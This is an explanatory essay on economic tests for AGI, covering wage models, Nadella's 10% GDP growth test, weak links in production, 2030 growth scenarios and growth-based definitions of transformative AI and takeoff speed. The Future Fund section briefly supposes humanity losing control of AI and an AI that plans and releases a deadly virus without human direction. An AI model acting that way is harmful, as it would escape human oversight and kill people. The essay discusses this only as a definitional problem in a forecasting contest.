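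Wages for the same work would also change. If an AI did an accountant's job equally well for 1% of the cost, accountants could not keep charging the old rate for long. Dividing AI revenue by wages therefore requires the same choice between old and new prices as applying the Charter's definition.

### What AGI does to wages

In Restrepo's model, the price of computing sets pay. Let α be the amount of computing it takes to replace one person's work, and let A be the extra output that the economy gets from one more unit of computing. Once machines can do all the work that growth depends on, a person who does such work earns

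wage = A × α

An employer will pay this much because a worker frees computing for other uses, but it will not pay more because it could use computing instead. People who can choose among several kinds of work that machines also do earn the most in the one where a machine needs the most computing. Any supplementary work left to people pays less than A × α, or firms would automate it.

Pay then stops growing, while output keeps growing with the supply of computing, so the labor share of income falls toward zero without any pay cut. Suppose there are 100 people, and replacing each person's work would take one unit of computing. If the economy has 100 units of computing, people earn half of all income. If it has 9,900 units, they earn 1%, although each person's pay is the same.

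Restrepo also argues that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. Suppose a small group of workers could move to a zone without AGI and produce exactly what they used to. If they could produce more there than outside, the economy would gain from the move, and in a competitive market someone would take advantage of that gain. So the group must already contribute at least as much outside, and in this model workers are paid what they contribute.

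This argument requires computing and human skill to be the only scarce inputs. If production also needs land, the workers in the zone have to take some from the AGI economy, and the proof fails. The guarantee also covers workers as a whole, so some of them could lose heavily. And Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy with no computing at all. Today's workers already earn more than that because machines do part of the work around them, so their wages could fall a long way and still be higher than in an economy without computers.

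The speed of the change depends on what is scarce. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually, and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful but knowledge of how to automate tasks is scarce, wages jump, because firms automate each task as soon as someone works out how. People with the last skill that machines lack can earn a large premium, which disappears the moment machines acquire that skill.

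Korinek and Suh (2024) concentrate on that kind of loss in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They rank the small tasks that make up human work by how much computing a machine needs for them. Machines can do every task below a rising threshold, and an abundance of one task can't easily make up for a lack of another. Automation lowers wages by displacing workers. It also raises them, because it makes the economy more productive and encourages people to build more machines, which make the remaining human tasks more valuable.

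The race between these effects has a simple form. Let K be the stock of machines and L the number of workers, in units where one machine does as much of an automated task as one worker. Under the model's basic assumptions, labor stays scarce as long as the automated share of tasks is below

K / (K + L)

With four machines for every worker, that line is at 80%. If machines can do 70% of tasks, workers are the scarce input and earn a premium. If automation suddenly reaches 85%, there are more workers than the remaining tasks need. Some have to compete with machines, and every worker's wage falls to what one machine earns. If the economy then builds machines until there are nine for each worker, the line moves up to 90% and wages recover.

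Wages' long-run recovery depends on whether there is a most complex human task. If there is one, machines eventually reach it, and wages collapse however much people save. In simulations where this happens within five or twenty years, output grows up to ten times as fast as in a business-as-usual scenario. If there is always a large enough supply of harder tasks, wages can rise forever. Korinek and Suh also consider "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, which society might keep for people even when machines could do them. Enough of these jobs could have the same effect as an endless supply of harder tasks.

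Restrepo finds a floor under wages, while Korinek and Suh find a collapse, mostly because they measure wage changes from different starting points. In Korinek and Suh's basic equations, the wage after full automation is the same as in an economy with no machines. That is a collapse compared with the high wages just before machines take over the last tasks, but no loss compared with the wage before any automation, which is Restrepo's starting point.

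### Wages below subsistence

The most pessimistic of these forecasts adds something that machines can't make. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett writes output as

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

where A is the level of technology, L is labor (including AGI workers), K is capital, W is land or another fixed resource, and the three exponents add up to 1. If labor and capital both grow by a factor of n while land stays the same, wages change by a factor of n^(−c). Suppose c is 0.1, which is only an illustration. An economy with a thousand times as many workers, human and artificial, and a thousand times as much capital would then pay half the old wage. With a million times as many, it would pay a quarter.

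Since the Industrial Revolution, better technology has more than made up for this, but Barnett replies that technology can't improve forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, more AGIs mean lower wages. In the past, wages could not stay below what people need to survive, because people died and labor became scarce again. With AGIs, wages could stay below that level if an AGI costs less to run than a person costs to feed.

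Barnett accepts the common reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning that they would give up less than machines by doing some kinds of work, so both sides gain from trade. But he points out that this only guarantees some job, which may not pay enough to buy food. He guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

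The argument from physical limits supports Barnett's long-run number better than his short-run one, because he thinks technology is still far from those limits. For the next 20 years, he relies instead on the possibility that AGIs multiply faster than the railroads, factories and other equipment they need to work with. This is the race Korinek and Suh describe, and AGIs could also speed up construction of the equipment.

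### Why the models disagree

The economist Philip Trammell writes that in almost every economic model, full automation would greatly increase output and greatly reduce the labor share. Total wages equal output multiplied by the labor share, so they rise or fall depending on which change is larger.

In one of Trammell's examples, machines can replace people but still help them a little:

Y = (√(AK) + √(BL))²

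Here AK is the effective amount of capital and BL the effective amount of labor. If both equal 100 and there are 100 workers, output is 400, each worker earns 2, and the labor share is 50%. If effective capital rises to 10,000, output rises to 12,100 and each worker earns 11, more than five times as much, but the labor share falls to 9%.

In simple models like this one, the direction of wages depends on whether machines still help workers at all or have become perfect substitutes for them. It also depends on returns to scale, meaning whether doubling all labor and capital doubles output.

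| If labor and capital both double | Machines still help workers a little | Machines are perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Output less than doubles | Unclear | Wages fall |
| Output doubles | Wages rise | Unclear |
| Output more than doubles | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Barnett's long-run forecast fits the case where wages fall. Trammell thinks output roughly doubles in practice, because natural resources receive only a small share of today's income. A commenter under Trammell's post, evidently Barnett, wrote that the two agree on the conditions under which wages would fall but may disagree on how likely those conditions are.

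Trammell also objects to a calculation by Korinek and Suh which suggests that wages would settle at a low level once machines became perfect substitutes for workers. Korinek and Suh gradually make machines and people interchangeable while holding another number in the formula fixed. Trammell argues that holding a different number fixed would be just as reasonable and could give an arbitrarily different wage, and reports that Anton Korinek agreed there was no particular reason for their choice.

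Wages can fall even in cells where the table shows them rising, if investors can earn more by putting their money elsewhere than by equipping workers. Suppose that machines can either produce things alone or serve as tools for people. As machines working alone become more productive, investors move capital away from the tools. In a simple model where capital and labor contribute equally to the work that people do with tools, each doubling in the productivity of machines working alone halves wages, unless the tools also improve.

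| Forecast | What happens to wages | Assumption that drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Restrepo | They settle at the cost of the computing that would replace the worker, and in total are no lower than before computing | Computing and skill are the only scarce inputs |
| Barnett | They eventually fall below subsistence | Land or energy is fixed, and technology stops improving |
| Korinek and Suh, with a hardest task | They collapse at full automation | Machines can reach the hardest thing people do |
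| Korinek and Suh, without one | They can rise forever | Enough tasks always remain too hard for machines |
| Trammell, with two uses of capital | They fall | Machines working alone improve faster than workers' tools |

A fall in average wages is therefore a poor test of AGI, because AGI could raise wages and ordinary automation could lower them for years. The labor share is a better candidate, since economists largely agree that AGI would lower it. But it would not become very low until people had built enough machines to produce more than the whole human workforce, and by then AGI would be obvious without the test. A small fall would come sooner, but automation has caused small falls before.

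A low labor share also does not mean that people are poor. Trammell expects that after full automation, most people would live on investments or on money that governments redistribute.

### Jobs and pay in late 2026

The US figures for November 2026, with unemployment at 4% and the smallest yearly pay gain in almost six years, fit most of these scenarios. Low unemployment suggests that AI has not replaced workers on a large scale, which could be because models can't do whole jobs or because firms have not yet used them that way. It could also mean that people who lost work to AI soon found other work.

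Imas expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or market structure (the number and size of firms), as happens in the fourteen-person economy. Radio Radio's *Intelligenza artificiale, "Prima dei posti di lavoro a cadere saranno gli stipendi"* (2026) concludes that steady employment is therefore weak evidence that AI is having no effect. If so, the slow growth in pay deserves more attention than the unemployment rate.

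The order could be different in practice. Wages in the model adjust at once, but real employers seldom cut their current employees' pay. They are more likely to hold back raises and hire fewer beginners, so hiring might fall first. Giorgio Bianchi, a commentator quoted by Radio Radio, thinks entry-level jobs are the most exposed.

Employing fewer beginners would also distort the average wage. Suppose a firm has 90 experienced workers on $30 an hour and 10 beginners on $15, for an average of $28.50. If AI replaces all the beginners, average pay rises by about 5%, although nobody has had a raise. Conversely, a large effect on a few people can barely change the average. If AI cut pay by 10% for one worker in ten, and those workers had earned the average wage, average pay would fall by only 1%, which an ordinary slowdown could also cause.

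Rising wages would not show that AGI is far away, either. In Korinek and Suh's model, with a fixed number of workers and machines, automation first raises wages and lowers them only once it has spread to most tasks. Wages could therefore still be rising a year before full automation. Data on particular occupations would be more useful than any average, especially the rates in new freelance contracts for work that AI can do from start to finish, because those rates can change within weeks.

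## GDP growth as the test of AGI

GDP includes both wages and profits, so a test based on its growth does not depend on who receives the income from AI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed the best-known test of this kind in 2025. In *Satya Nadella*, a podcast interview with Patel that February, he said, "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%." At an investment firm's meeting soon afterward, he said AGI would have arrived "when, say, the developed world is growing at 10%", according to GeekWire (2025).

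In the interview where he proposed the GDP growth test, Satya Nadella also complained about "benchmark hacking". He offers the test as an alternative to letting AI companies judge their own success. People in the industry like to compare AI to the Industrial Revolution, and he wants to see comparable growth before he accepts the comparison.

In the podcast he also mentioned 7%, and 5% after inflation for the developed world. These are different tests, since an economy with 10% nominal growth and 5% inflation has real growth of only about 5%. From here on, the test means 10% real growth in developed countries. By comparison, US real growth was 2.8% in 2024.

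Nadella also suggested that growth may have peaked at 10% during the Industrial Revolution, but that figure is much too high. British output grew by less than 3% a year on average in that period, so the Industrial Revolution, which he takes as his model, would have failed a 10% test.

### The case for a growth test

GDP is much harder to game than a benchmark. To raise US growth by one percentage point, an AI lab would have to add about $300 billion of output in a year. Government statisticians calculate GDP, and they have no stake in whether AGI exists. They used the same measure long before anyone sold a language model, so nobody designed it to make AI look good or bad.

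Growth can also show whether AI is worth paying for outside the AI industry. Nadella told Patel that the big winners should be the ordinary companies that use AI. He has also said that the "social permission" to invest huge sums in AI should come from productivity gains across many sectors. If AI companies ask for land and electricity on the grounds that AI will make everybody richer, people can fairly ask to see the effect in the statistics.

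The test suits Microsoft. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"* points out that the growth of its cloud business depends on wide adoption of AI. When Nadella spoke, Microsoft also stood to lose rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed, so it had a reason to prefer a test that is hard to pass. Neither interest determines whether 10% growth is a good sign of AGI, which depends on what goes into a growth rate.

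### How statisticians compute growth

An economy produces bread, haircuts and software, which have no common unit. Statisticians therefore work out how much the quantity of each good has grown and take an average, with more weight on the goods that people spend more on:

g = Σ σᵢgᵢ

Here gᵢ is the growth in the quantity of good i, σᵢ is its share of total spending, and the shares add up to 1. In an example from Trammell (2026), *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, a good accounts for 20% of spending, so if people consume 1% more of it, overall growth rises by 0.2 percentage points.

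Spending shares change from year to year. When machines make a good so cheap that people spend a smaller share of their money on it, as in the earlier example of automated farming, the same percentage growth in its output adds less to GDP growth.

GDP also leaves out most of what people get for free. Someone who asks a free chatbot about a tax return instead of paying an accountant $300 lowers GDP by $300, unless they spend the money on something else. A meal adds more to GDP when a restaurant cooks it than when a parent does. Trammell regards these gaps as measurement problems that statisticians could in principle fix, for instance by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a free product.

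Trammell sees a deeper problem that better data would not solve. GDP's reputation as a measure of prosperity rests on comparisons between countries and between periods. People in high-GDP countries nearly always live better than people in low-GDP ones, and most countries have become both richer and better places to live over the past century. A growth test for AGI instead compares possible futures with different technologies, and Trammell argues that the link between GDP and prosperity is weak in that comparison.

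### Weak links

A growth test can miss a very capable AI because of weak links, which are tasks that are hard to automate and hard to do without. In the model in Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), if an economy had an infinite supply of every task except one, its total output would equal the output of that one task. Similarly, an airline with unlimited fuel and aircraft still could not fly more passengers than its airports could handle.

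How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, tasks must be combined in fixed proportions. Above 1, the economy can do without any single task. Jones and Tonetti assume values below 1, and an earlier version of their paper used 0.5 as its baseline.

Suppose all tasks fall into two groups that start out with equal shares of spending. With an elasticity of 0.5, total output Y is the harmonic mean of their outputs a and b, the same kind of average that set a firm's competence in the fourteen-person economy:

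Y = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

Output starts at 1 in both groups of tasks, so Y is 1. AI then keeps raising the first group's output, while the second group's output stays the same.

| Output of the first group | Total output | First group's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0% |

Going from 10 to 100 is a far bigger technical feat than going from 1 to 2, but raises total output by much less. Even if half of all tasks cost nothing, output would only double. If that doubling took ten years, it would add about 7 percentage points to annual growth. With ordinary growth of 2%, the economy would grow by about 9% a year, which would not meet Nadella's test.

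In this example, the people who used to do the first group of tasks are left without work. If they all moved to the second group and were as good at the work as those already there, its output would double too. Total output would then be four times as high as at the start, which is growth of 15% a year over ten years or 7% a year over twenty. The true figure probably lies between the case where no one moves and the case where everyone does, since few accountants can quickly become electricians.

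The same AI can pass or fail the GDP growth test, depending on how quickly firms adopt it and where displaced workers go. Because a growth rate measures the speed of a change, growth drops back once firms have finished adopting the AI, even though the AI is as capable as ever.

The result is also very sensitive to the elasticity.

| Elasticity | Output multiplies by, if displaced workers stay idle | Growth per year over ten years | Output multiplies by, if they all move | Growth per year over ten years |
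|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 2% | 2.5 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7% | 4 | 15% |
| 0.8 | 16 | 32% | 32 | 41% |

Economists have not measured the elasticity of substitution between tasks well. They have mostly estimated the elasticity between capital and labor as a whole, and Jones and Tonetti, in the earlier version of their paper, cite surveys of those estimates with a typical median of about 0.5. They argue that the elasticity between tasks should be no higher than that, because when firms shift tasks from workers to machines, capital and labor look easier to substitute for each other than the tasks are. Other estimates for tasks and occupations range from below 1 to above 1.

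Their best evidence is the history of computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of US business income going to the owners of computers and related technology rose only to about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0%. This matches the pattern in the first table, where the supply of one input grows so much that its price falls far enough to reduce its total earnings. The history of computers does not prove that AI will follow the same path, because computers could not take over most of the tasks around them.

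### What weak links do to forecasts

Jones and Tonetti also use weak links to explain past growth. They estimate that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each does. But most productivity growth came from moving more tasks to machines, which removed one weak link after another. If US businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

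The forecasts depend on how fast automation continues. If AI extends the historical pattern for the private economy, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, income becomes infinite in the model around 2060, though growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links.

Jones and Tonetti's argument about weak links is more reliable than any of their forecast dates, because their numbers are shaky. They estimated how many tasks firms had automated by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and they call the measurement "heroic". Their forecasts also changed a good deal between the January and March versions of the paper.

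According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Charles Jones expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era and to keep improving very fast, but to have a modest effect on growth in the medium term. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each side takes weak links.

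Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) is a reply from the optimists' side. It puts growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario at 13% by 2040 but predicts at least 30% by then, arguing that automation will happen earlier than they assume. Both figures are above the 10% in Nadella's test, so this disagreement matters less to the test than the choice between the fast scenario and the slow one. In the slow scenario, nobody alive today is likely to see 10% growth from AI, even if machines come to do most tasks.

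An AI that could do all cognitive work but no physical work would be AGI on many definitions, yet it could well fail Nadella's test because physical work would remain a weak link. Cognitive occupations employ about 62% of US workers, and labor earns about 60% of income. If cognitive workers earned the average wage, their work would account for about 37% of the economy. With an elasticity of 0.5, making all of that work free would raise output by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.37), or about 1.6. Spread over ten years, that adds roughly 5% a year, not counting what displaced workers would produce in new jobs or the extra machines firms would build.

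The weak links that limit AI's effect on growth do not necessarily delay the harm it can do. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that when a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, breaking one link can do great damage. An AI that is superhuman at software could help a criminal attack the financial system long before it has much effect on growth.

### New goods after full automation

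Weak links can't hold back an economy in which machines do everything. Trammell argues that measured growth could stay low even then, because people would spend their money on new things.

He starts with an economy that produces only food. Output grows by 5% a year, so GDP does too. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. People can enjoy only so much food, so as it becomes plentiful its price falls faster than its quantity rises, and a growing share of their spending goes to music.

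| Share of spending on quartets | GDP growth |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 25% | 4% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 90% | 1.4% |
| Nearly 100% | Nearly 1% |

Everybody has at least as much food as before, and music as well. People are better off than they would have been without quartets, but growth has dropped by four-fifths.

If the quartets later disappeared, people would have the same food as if nobody had ever played a quartet, but real GDP would be lower. The slow growth of music would have pulled down average growth for years, and its disappearance would then count as a loss. Two economies that produce the same goods can therefore have different real GDP because of what they produced in the past.

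None of this would happen if everyone had the same tastes and, at given prices, split their budget the same way however rich they became. But a billionaire spends a much smaller share on basic food than a hungry person does.

Trammell goes further with a model in which one good after another becomes free while growth never changes. The goods are numbered along an endless line. At time t, every good up to number t is free, and people consume as much of it as they want. A good at distance i from being free costs i to make. People can get only limited satisfaction from any one good, so they spend their whole budget on goods with i below 1, and buy −ln(i) units of each.

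Over time, each good moves closer to the front of the line. Its price falls to zero and the quantity people buy rises without limit. The table shows four goods at one moment, with spending weights scaled to average 1 across all the goods people pay for.

| Distance from being free | Quantity bought | Weight in spending | Growth rate | Weight × growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 10.5 | 4 |
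| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.9 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.92 | 4.3 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.18 | 21.7 | 4 |

Output of the goods closest to being free grows explosively, but by then people spend almost nothing on them. Every good contributes the same amount to growth, so GDP grows at a constant rate of 4 per unit of time. The unit is arbitrary, and if it were 200 years, GDP would grow 2% a year forever.

Trammell gives the example of books. Anyone can open as many copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like for free, so in a sense the supply of old stories has already exploded. That growth doesn't show up in GDP because readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

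The model is weaker evidence about AGI than it first seems, because it assumes that new goods reach the front of the line at a steady pace, and an AGI might speed up the whole line. If everything in the model happened a hundred times as fast, GDP growth would be a hundred times as high. For growth to stay low, AI would also have to change the mix of what people buy.

Trammell describes one way AI could increase research but slow productivity growth. Suppose a fixed number of researchers could raise productivity by 5% a year if they worked on a single good, but have to divide their time among all goods. With five goods, productivity grows by 1% a year. If AI then increased the amount of research tenfold and the number of goods twentyfold, growth would fall to 0.5%, though people would have 100 kinds of goods to choose from instead of five. No one knows whether AI would expand variety faster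 than research.

### Trammell's own forecast

In spite of all this, Trammell thinks that extremely fast growth is "a natural central case" if machines come to do everything. His reasoning is simple. Suppose each robot can produce enough in a year to build A new robots, and people put a fraction s of all output into building them. The number of robots, and with it the economy, then grows at a rate of

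s × A

If a robot could build two others in a year and half of output went into robots, the economy would double every year without any new technology. Trammell thinks the number of robots that one robot can build in a year could become enormous. Some octopuses multiply at a rate of 250,000 a year, and he sees no reason why factories full of specialized machines should be slower than an animal that has to build its young inside its own body. If they matched that rate, the economy would grow millions of times as fast as it does today.

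Even assuming full automation, he is very unsure how high growth would peak, and the middle half of his estimates runs from ten times to a trillion times today's rate. He also gives a chance of about one in three that something in fixed supply holds GDP back before growth has risen tenfold. It might be land, natural beaches, some part of government, or the value that people place on being served by a person. He notes that a ban on renting out beaches could make GDP growth explode again, even though it would make people worse off.

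Trammell thinks there is about a 50% chance that growth peaks at no more than ten times its current rate. Ten times the recent rate in rich countries would be about 20%, so his median case would eventually meet Nadella's test. But he finds it entirely plausible that slow adoption and regulation would first hold growth down for two or three decades. Nadella's test might be useless for most of that time, even if it eventually gave the right result.

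### Three scenarios for 2030

The Anthropic Institute, a research group at Anthropic, has studied a much shorter period. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models how different assumptions about AI would affect the US economy by the start of 2030. Charles Jones of the weak-links paper is a co-author, and the model uses the same elasticity of 0.5. The scenarios are not predictions and are not assigned probabilities.

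Each scenario sets separate numbers for what AI can do, how much of it firms actually use, and how much each use helps.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those that people do with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
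| GDP growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, and growth easily passes Nadella's threshold. In the substantial scenario, growth of 5.4% would beat the best year of the dot-com boom (4.7% in 1999) but still fall well short of Nadella's threshold. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes the AI in the substantial scenario as capable of half of all knowledge work, though people still do most of that work without it.

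The model multiplies the share of tasks AI can do by the share of those tasks for which firms use it, and does not use either number separately. If AI could do 50% of all tasks but firms used it for 24% of those, AI would be used for 12% of all tasks, as in the substantial scenario. Growth would be about the same as in that scenario, even though the AI could do every task that AI can do in the extreme scenario. We therefore cannot infer how capable AI is from the growth rate without also knowing how much firms use it.

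Growth also depends on factors unrelated to AI's abilities, such as how easily the economy can build more machines. In the extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is between 21% and 43% higher than it would be without AI, depending on that assumption alone.

Growth figures can't yet show which scenario is closest to reality. All three start from the same point in mid-2026, when people did roughly 1.4% of tasks with AI, and they hardly diverge before the end of 2027. Ordinary growth in 2027 could still be followed by 15% growth in 2029.

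The model covers only cognitive work. It leaves out rapid progress in robotics and some of the ways AI could speed up its own development, so Korinek and colleagues regard their estimate of AI's effect on innovation as a lower bound. The omission of self-improvement effects is odd for the extreme scenario, which Anthropic thinks would probably require AI that improves itself. The model takes the improved AI as given and calculates only its effect on the economy.

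Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI, and ran the model on the answers of the 3,259 who responded to every question. The median answers implied growth of 5.3% in 2030. For about a quarter of these people, the implied growth was roughly 10% or more, which amounts to a forecast of AGI by Nadella's definition, although they were not asked to predict growth.

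### What the extra output would be for

Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, objects to this way of forecasting in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026). She calls it a supply-side approach, because forecasters start with how much more people could produce and rarely ask what they would want the extra output for. In her view, growth comes from problems that people still want solved, so a problem stops contributing to growth once technology has solved it.

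Coyle imagines a monk in 1450 who copies manuscripts by hand. Scribes across Europe then produced perhaps 50,000 manuscripts a year. Within fifty years of the first printing press, the figure for books was in the millions. The monk might have predicted that printing would become the main source of economic growth. Printing helped bring about the Scientific Revolution and mass literacy, but today it makes up 0.5% of Britain's GDP. Electricity generation, which almost everything else depends on, makes up about 2%. Coyle expects AGI's share of GDP to shrink similarly as its products become cheap, and she thinks people will put more value on trust and handmade things.

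Her examples are good evidence that the industry behind a great invention ends up small, but weaker evidence about total growth. Cheap electricity made many other goods possible, and their growth counted in GDP even as electricity's own share fell. The Anthropic Institute's model also includes the effect she describes, because an elasticity below 1 means spending moves away from whatever becomes cheap. The model still produces 15% growth when the change is fast enough.

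The criticism is stronger when it comes to demand. Korinek and colleagues assume that displaced workers move into other jobs once they find them, and they acknowledge that their model leaves out the possibility that people who lose their jobs cut their spending and make things worse. The model also doesn't address whether people would want 40% more goods and services within three and a half years. Nadella made a similar point when he told Patel that growth "can't just be supply-side". If he and Coyle are right, his own test partly measures how quickly people think of new things to want, and an AGI could fail it because its customers were already satisfied.

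### Growth without AGI

Growth can also pass 10% without AGI. China and several other East Asian economies grew by around 10% a year for long stretches, mostly by building factories and adopting methods richer countries already used. Coyle compares the extreme scenario to China's rise.

Nadella's second wording excludes most catch-up growth because it covers only developed countries, but the wording he used with Patel includes it. If poorer countries produced 40% of the world's output and grew by 16%, while rich countries grew by 6%, the world would be growing at 10%. AI might well help poorer countries catch up faster, but they would be doing things that people had already worked out how to do.

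Rich countries have had false alarms too. US output grew by more than 15% in each year from 1941 to 1943, as the country built weapons for the Second World War. In the third quarter of 2020 it grew at an annual rate of more than 30% because businesses reopened after the first pandemic lockdowns. Ireland's GDP rose by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved valuable assets there on paper. Averaging growth over all developed countries would prevent a false alarm from a case like Ireland, but not from a worldwide recovery from a pandemic.

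Spending on data centers already helps to lift US growth, and it could cause another false alarm. If enough companies greatly increased this spending because they believed in AGI, they would raise GDP for a while. Patel asked Nadella why Microsoft did not spend $800 billion a year instead of $80 billion if it really believed that 10% growth was possible. Nadella told him that the industry would build too many data centers, and that he looked forward to renting the extra capacity cheaply in 2027 and 2028.

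It would be hard to reach 10% growth by building data centers. Only an increase in construction adds to growth, so companies that spent the same amount every year would add nothing after the first. In a $30 trillion economy that was otherwise growing at 2%, spending on data centers would have to rise by $2.4 trillion in a single year, not counting imported equipment. That is thirty times the $80 billion Microsoft planned to invest in 2025. The next year, spending would have to rise by another $2.6 trillion. Nadella's lower figure of 5% would be easier to reach through construction alone, because an increase of $900 billion would be enough.

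A government that saw AGI as a matter of national survival might spend on the wartime scale of 1941, which would produce record growth before any AGI existed. Requiring several years of fast growth in many countries at once would help rule out such temporary booms, but it would also delay the result, since an economy growing at 10% a year would already be 61% larger after five years.

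## Economic growth as the measure of an intelligence explosion

Nadella proposed a growth test because he doubted AI companies' claims about their own progress. Several researchers had chosen economic growth years earlier because they expected extremely powerful AI, worried about its effects, and needed a way to say how soon and how suddenly it might arrive. An intelligence explosion is hard to observe because it would take place inside a few private laboratories. World output figures are public, economists have estimates going back thousands of years, and people can forecast output without agreeing on what intelligence is.

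Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, also saw rapid growth as a sign of other changes from powerful AI, such as military advantages. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, was deciding how to divide its money between AI risk and other causes. Its report *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* explains that even a rough date for "transformative AI" helps with that decision.

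### Transformative AI

In 2016 the foundation first defined transformative AI as AI that would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher there, restated the definition in terms of economic growth. World output grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, so growth became ten times as fast. In her version, transformative AI would make growth ten times as fast again, raising it from today's 2% or 3% a year to between 20% and 30%.

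Under Cotra's definition, software is transformative if it *would* speed up growth tenfold, assuming that people used it everywhere it was profitable. The definition therefore tests what the software is capable of. If a company built such software and kept it secret, transformative AI would exist even though GDP growth hadn't changed. Prices still matter, as they do in OpenAI's Charter, because what is profitable depends on wages and the cost of computing.

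Cotra's definition of transformative AI depends on what the software would do to growth if it were used. Open Philanthropy's report on explosive growth leaves out that condition and describes Cotra's transformative AI as AI "which drives" world output to grow by 20% to 30% a year. If regulators kept the software off the market for ten years, it would be transformative at once under Cotra's wording and ten years later under the report's.

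### A prize that had to count extinction

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its mind about AI. It thought there was a 20% chance of AGI by 2043. It also thought that if AGI arrived by 2070, there was a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of it and go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential.

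To define AGI, the fund imagined a world in which a computer program could do any job any person can do, for $25 an hour or less. The fund would consider AGI developed once AI systems caused a transformation as profound, "in economic terms or otherwise", as the one that would follow in such a world. AI could meet this definition without doing every job.

The fund then had to add that an AI that caused human extinction would automatically count as AGI, because extinction might not show up as rapid GDP growth.

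A made-up example shows how much this caveat matters. Suppose that powerful AI arrives in 100 possible futures and ends in catastrophe in 15 of them, matching the fund's 15% estimate. In 10 of those 15, the catastrophe comes before growth speeds up. A definition based on growth alone would exclude those 10 futures, leaving 5 catastrophes in 90, or about 6%. The fund had offered $500,000 to anyone who persuaded it to lower its estimate to 7%. Without the caveat, a contestant could have argued for the prize on the basis of the definition, without showing that AI was any less dangerous.

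The caveat led a reader to ask whether AGI would exist if a person used AI to make a virus that wiped out humanity. The answer was no, but an AI that formed the plan itself and released the virus without human direction would probably count, even if it could not yet produce as much as a fully automated economy. This answer made a definition originally based on wages of $25 an hour depend on what an AI intended.

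FTX went bankrupt before the contest ended, and Open Philanthropy ran a smaller one. Open Philanthropy defined AGI by capability, as AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks" at roughly human cost or less. "Strategically" valuable tasks include work that brings power even if nobody would pay for it. Open Philanthropy added that it was really interested in the potential threat to humanity's existence from advanced AI.

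### Which doubling comes first

Cotra's and the Future Fund's definitions are about whether powerful AI has arrived. Christiano wanted to measure takeoff speed, which is how quickly the world goes from AI with modest influence to AI with overwhelming influence. In 2018 he proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast otherwise.

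To compare this with the other thresholds, one can convert a growth rate g into a doubling time:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

| Threshold | Growth per year | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| World economy today | About 3% | 23 years |
| Nadella's test | 10% | 7.3 years |
| Christiano's four-year doubling | 19% | 4 years |
| Transformative AI | 20% to 30% | 3.8 to 2.6 years |
| Christiano's one-year doubling | 100% | 1 year |

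The four-year doubling requires almost the same growth rate as the lower figure for transformative AI. In a slow takeoff, as Christiano defines it, people would therefore live with roughly that much growth for several years before it sped up further. Even this growth would be far faster than anything in modern history.

Unlike the other tests, Christiano's depends on the order of events. If growth is 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in four successive years and 100% in the fifth, output has grown 2.4-fold before the explosive year, so takeoff is slow. If growth is instead 3%, 5%, 8% and 15% before the 100% year, output has grown by only a third, so takeoff is fast. The second sequence still passes Nadella's test a year before the explosion.

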